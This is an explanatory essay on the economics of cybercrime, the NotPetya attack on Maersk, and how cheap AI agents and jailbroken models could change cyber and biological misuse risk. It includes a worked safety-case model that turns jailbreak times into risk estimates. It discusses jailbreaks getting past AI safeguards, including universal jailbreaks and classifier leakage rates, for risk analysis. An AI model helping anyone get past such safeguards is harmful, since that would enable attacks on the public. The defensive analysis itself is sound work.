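Punishment can't be the whole explanation, since many online criminals live where the victim's police can't reach them. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why most internet users get through each year unharmed if, as Schell argued, an attacker needs only one weakness, which should make nearly everyone a victim. They answered that someone who attacks a million people has to make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name might open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names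 of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attacks, has to exceed the average cost. The attacker also faces the same base-rate problem as intrusion detection. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attack in 20 has to be profitable, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

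Breaking into a computer also doesn't guarantee a profit. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and forwards it irreversibly. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned only $2.7 million. He adds in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that criminals who put effort into each victim concentrate on the few richest ones, so most people never experience most attacks.

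Andrew Odlyzko's 2019 essay *Cybersecurity is not very important* argued that the world was doing well and had escaped the digital catastrophes that experts kept predicting. Odlyzko, a mathematician, expected "chewing gum and baling wire" to keep providing adequate security. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that well-known precautions would have prevented most of the damaging attacks, and that companies hadn't taken them because crime stayed within bounds. He also saw an advantage in messy software, because intruders rarely understand it well enough to leave no trace. The xz back door fits this argument, since it was discovered because it slowed down logins.

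Odlyzko expected a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" eventually, and thought governments should prepare mainly by making recovery faster. Schneier (2019), in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, agreed with him about the past but worried that security failures would endanger lives once computers controlled physical machines. Thirty years without a catastrophe would also be unsurprising even if the risk were 2% a year, since 0.98³⁰ is about 55%. The good record is therefore strong evidence about everyday crime but weak evidence about rare disasters.

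### What the losses have been

In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Ross Anderson and his colleagues estimated what cybercrime cost a typical citizen each year. Old offences now committed by computer, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a few hundred dollars. Payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and crimes that exist only because of computers cost tens of cents. Defending against the last two kinds also cost tens of dollars, so the team recommended spending less on prevention and more on response, especially on prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals.

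Recent estimates are higher. DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) puts the annual cost of significant attacks on British businesses at £14.7 billion, or 0.5% of GDP. At the estimated average of £195,000 each, that implies about 75,000 attacks a year. Such figures are uncertain. A separate estimate for stolen intellectual property ranges from £1 billion to £8.5 billion.

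In the United States, victims reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI in 2025, five times as much as in 2020, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. Investment fraud accounted for $8.65 billion of this. Victims of such fraud usually send the money themselves, so patching would have prevented little of it. Reported ransomware losses were only $32 million, which must be a severe undercount. The FBI's report also covered AI separately for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts losses from complaints involving AI at $893 million, about 4% of all losses.

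A single attack can cost far more than these averages. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* describes the September 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost an estimated £1.9 billion and led the government to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017, is probably still the costliest attack on record. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", as Fortune (2018) reported, and put the damage at $10 billion.

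*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the attack of that name spread through Maersk, the Danish company that ran nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. The attackers hid the malware in updates to a tax program used by about 80% of Ukrainian businesses, and Maersk had the program on a computer in Odesa. From there, the malware used an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency to get into machines that lacked a Microsoft patch. It then collected passwords from those machines' memory and used them to get into patched ones. It demanded a ransom, but nobody could recover the scrambled files, even by paying.

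NotPetya paralyzed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. The company had backups of most servers, but not of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that determine who may use which system. Each controller could restore the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days and recovered fully in about two months. It estimated the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

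Before the attack, Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a safer network, but the plan was never carried out because it didn't count towards executives' bonuses. Afterwards, the company approved almost every security measure the staff requested. So even the worst case was recoverable and led to improvement, though recovery would have been much harder without the power cut in Ghana.

### What changes when attacks become cheap

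Herley's argument depends on attacks costing something. He acknowledged that if the cost fell to zero, the constraint on attackers would disappear and nobody could safely neglect any defense.

As an invented example, suppose one person in 10,000 would lose $20,000 to a carefully personalised fraud, and nobody else would lose anything. A criminal who tried it on everyone would take in an average of $2 per person. If researching and deceiving each person takes $10 of the criminal's time, the fraud loses $8 per attempt, so nobody tries it. If an AI agent can do the same work for 50 cents, the fraud makes $1.50 per attempt, and everyone becomes worth attacking. AI can also help criminals pick better targets by reading what people have posted about their jobs and families.

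AI helps criminals less with collecting money, since banks can still reverse transfers and money mules are still scarce. But cryptocurrency was already weakening that protection. Its payments are generally irreversible, and they were the main channel for investment and tech-support scams in 2025. Odlyzko's argument that messy software hinders attackers may weaken too, because a model that can read millions of lines of code is less likely to make mistakes when navigating it.

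The profit argument never applied to attackers who aren't after money. The people behind NotPetya wanted to punish companies for doing business in Ukraine, and a terrorist doesn't need the average attack to be profitable. Limited skill and small numbers have held these attackers back more, and AI models could make skill less of a limit.

### Which conditions still hold

Companies could learn from security failures because several conditions usually held. These conditions hold less well for attacks carried out with AI, and much less well for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

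| Condition | AI-assisted cyberattack | AI-assisted biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are bounded | Usually, though attacks on hospitals or power grids can kill | Not if the disease spreads from person to person |
| Failures are visible | Ransomware is, but spying often isn't | An outbreak is, but its cause may not be |
| Insurers can cover them | Partly | Hardly, since many policies exclude pandemics |
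| Victims can recover | Mostly, if they have backups | Deaths are permanent |
| The next version can be better | Yes, for software and hosted models | Yes, but perhaps only after enormous harm |

Cyberattacks don't meet all the conditions either. In 2024, a ransomware attack on a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals contributed to a patient's death. Some insurers of the drug company Merck refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and settled only after losing twice in court. Recovery also depends on skilled people. Maersk had up to 600 people at a time rebuilding its systems. If an AI-run campaign hit a thousand large companies in the same week, most of them would have to recover without that kind of help.

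Developers might not even learn from a biological attack. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began. If investigators couldn't tell whether an outbreak was natural, or didn't find out that the attacker had used a jailbroken model, the developer wouldn't know there was anything to fix.

Repeated attempts matter much more when one success is intolerable. Suppose people make 10,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A bank would be delighted to lose money to only one fraud attempt in 10,000, but the same success rate for attempts to start a pandemic would be disastrous. Keeping the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts to 1% would require each attempt to have only about a one in a million chance. Even Anthropic's 2025 classifiers let through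 a few percent of test jailbreaks.

However, someone who jailbreaks a model still has to complete the physical steps of an attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The table shows how much these steps can lower the risk, again using 10,000 attempts and invented odds.

| Chance of getting past the safeguards | Chance of completing the rest | Chance of at least one attack |
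|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Certain | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Certain, because a universal jailbreak is public | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a public jailbreak lets all the attempts through at once. The odds in the middle column may also be worse than history suggests if the model helps with the laboratory work. A cyberattack has fewer steps left after the jailbreak, because an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself. But the victim may still detect it, and can usually recover.

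### Turning jailbreak times into a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a developer can make this case by arguing that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious misuse. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that the safeguards work.

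Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what such an argument could look like. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Their imaginary developer wants to show that its model adds less than some threshold of expected harm per year, and goes about it as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
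2. Paid testers try to get the answers, and the developer records how long each tester takes. If the system would have banned a tester's account, the developer adds the time needed to get a new one.
3. A mathematical model works out how many attackers would persist for that long, and how many would succeed.
4. Testing continues after launch. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

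The third step works by shifting a curve. Let *p*₀(*t*) be an attacker's chance of success after *t* days with an unprotected model, and *p*ₛ(*t*) the chance with safeguards. If the attacker makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose a project needs 60 requests at two a day, and evading the safeguards adds 45 days, so it takes 75 days instead of 30. Suppose also that 100 people try each year, that 50 of them would persist for 30 days but only 10 for 75, and that 1% of those who finish succeed. The safeguards then cut the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 0.1. The developer multiplies that number by the expected damage from each success and subtracts the harm that would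 have happened without the model.

The argument therefore depends partly on the speed of repair. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so a one-month repair deadline was short enough. Both figures are illustrative. If a more capable model helped attackers finish in two weeks, a one-month deadline could be too long.

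Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, but think developers can compensate by choosing cautious numbers. The weakest assumption is probably that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. A model could also lead more people to try by making success look achievable, or help them do more damage. The simulation also assumes that a newly public jailbreak wouldn't attract anyone new.

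The safety case also covers only novices with less than $30,000, not skilled groups or states, and it fails if someone steals the weights.

The estimates of how many people would try, and for how long, come from surveys of experts, who have very few real cases to go on. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It is still useful because developers who use it must state their assumptions. Clymer and colleagues also admit that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do serious harm, or where the harm comes quickly. This is a major limitation for cyberattacks, since a jailbroken agent could do its damage within hours, before a monthly or even a daily repair.

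### Resilience, delay and withholding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the most pessimistic argument. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, and none has yet been a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is partly luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance, and physics might have allowed people to make them at home. If it had, somebody would have used one. If just one in a million of the world's eight billion people were willing to try, there would be 8,000 attempts. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 55%.

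Bostrom argues that if such a technology appears, the world would need far stronger policing and global governance, perhaps including surveillance of everyone. He recognises that this could lead to tyranny, and he doesn't claim that AI is a black ball.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for resilience instead. A model asked to write a marketing email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or use it for fraud, so in their view most defenses belong outside the model, in email filters and well-maintained servers. They also think that restricting AI to a few trusted parties would concentrate power and make society brittle, because one leak of a dangerous model would leave everyone who relied on the restriction defenseless.

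This argument is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same tools to find and fix their own flaws, and where good backups would have spared Maersk much of its trouble. Bostrom would reply that a defense may not exist, or may not arrive in time. COVID-19 vaccines came remarkably fast, but regulators first authorised one for general use about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and the disease had killed well over a million people by then. A resilience advocate can answer that better vaccines and air filtration are worth having anyway. Odlyzko similarly argued that protection against bioterrorism differs little from protection against natural pandemics. Universal surveillance, by contrast, would certainly do harm, even if the disaster it was meant to prevent never came.

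Others want to rely on the adaptation buffer, the delay before a new AI capability spreads. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, argued in 2025 that trying to keep capabilities from spreading would fail in the long run, because each one gets cheaper every year, so society should use the delay to prepare. But the buffer lasts only months, and building vaccine factories or stockpiling protective equipment takes years, so it does little for public health unless governments start preparing before the capability exists.

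The risk of irreversible harm is one reason to withhold some capabilities altogether. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has warned that identifying a virus capable of causing a pandemic could give thousands of people the means to start one, and that nobody can take such information back once it is public. Few people need this information for legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without such material did just as well on general tests.

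Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about brittleness applies here too, since attackers can easily restore filtered knowledge if they have the weights and the right data. Broad restrictions can also hinder the people who build defenses, as Fable 5's biology safeguards did. Withholding therefore makes most sense for narrow knowledge with few peaceful uses and no quick defense. Some knowledge about pandemic viruses fits that description, but most knowledge about software flaws doesn't.

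Safeguards and resilience can also work together, and Clymer and colleagues' model can be used to compare them. Safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks, while resilience reduces the damage from each one or makes attacks less likely to succeed. If protective equipment for essential workers halved the expected damage from an outbreak, it would reduce expected harm as much as safeguards that halved the number of attacks. The equipment would also protect against attackers who used an open model or no AI at all.
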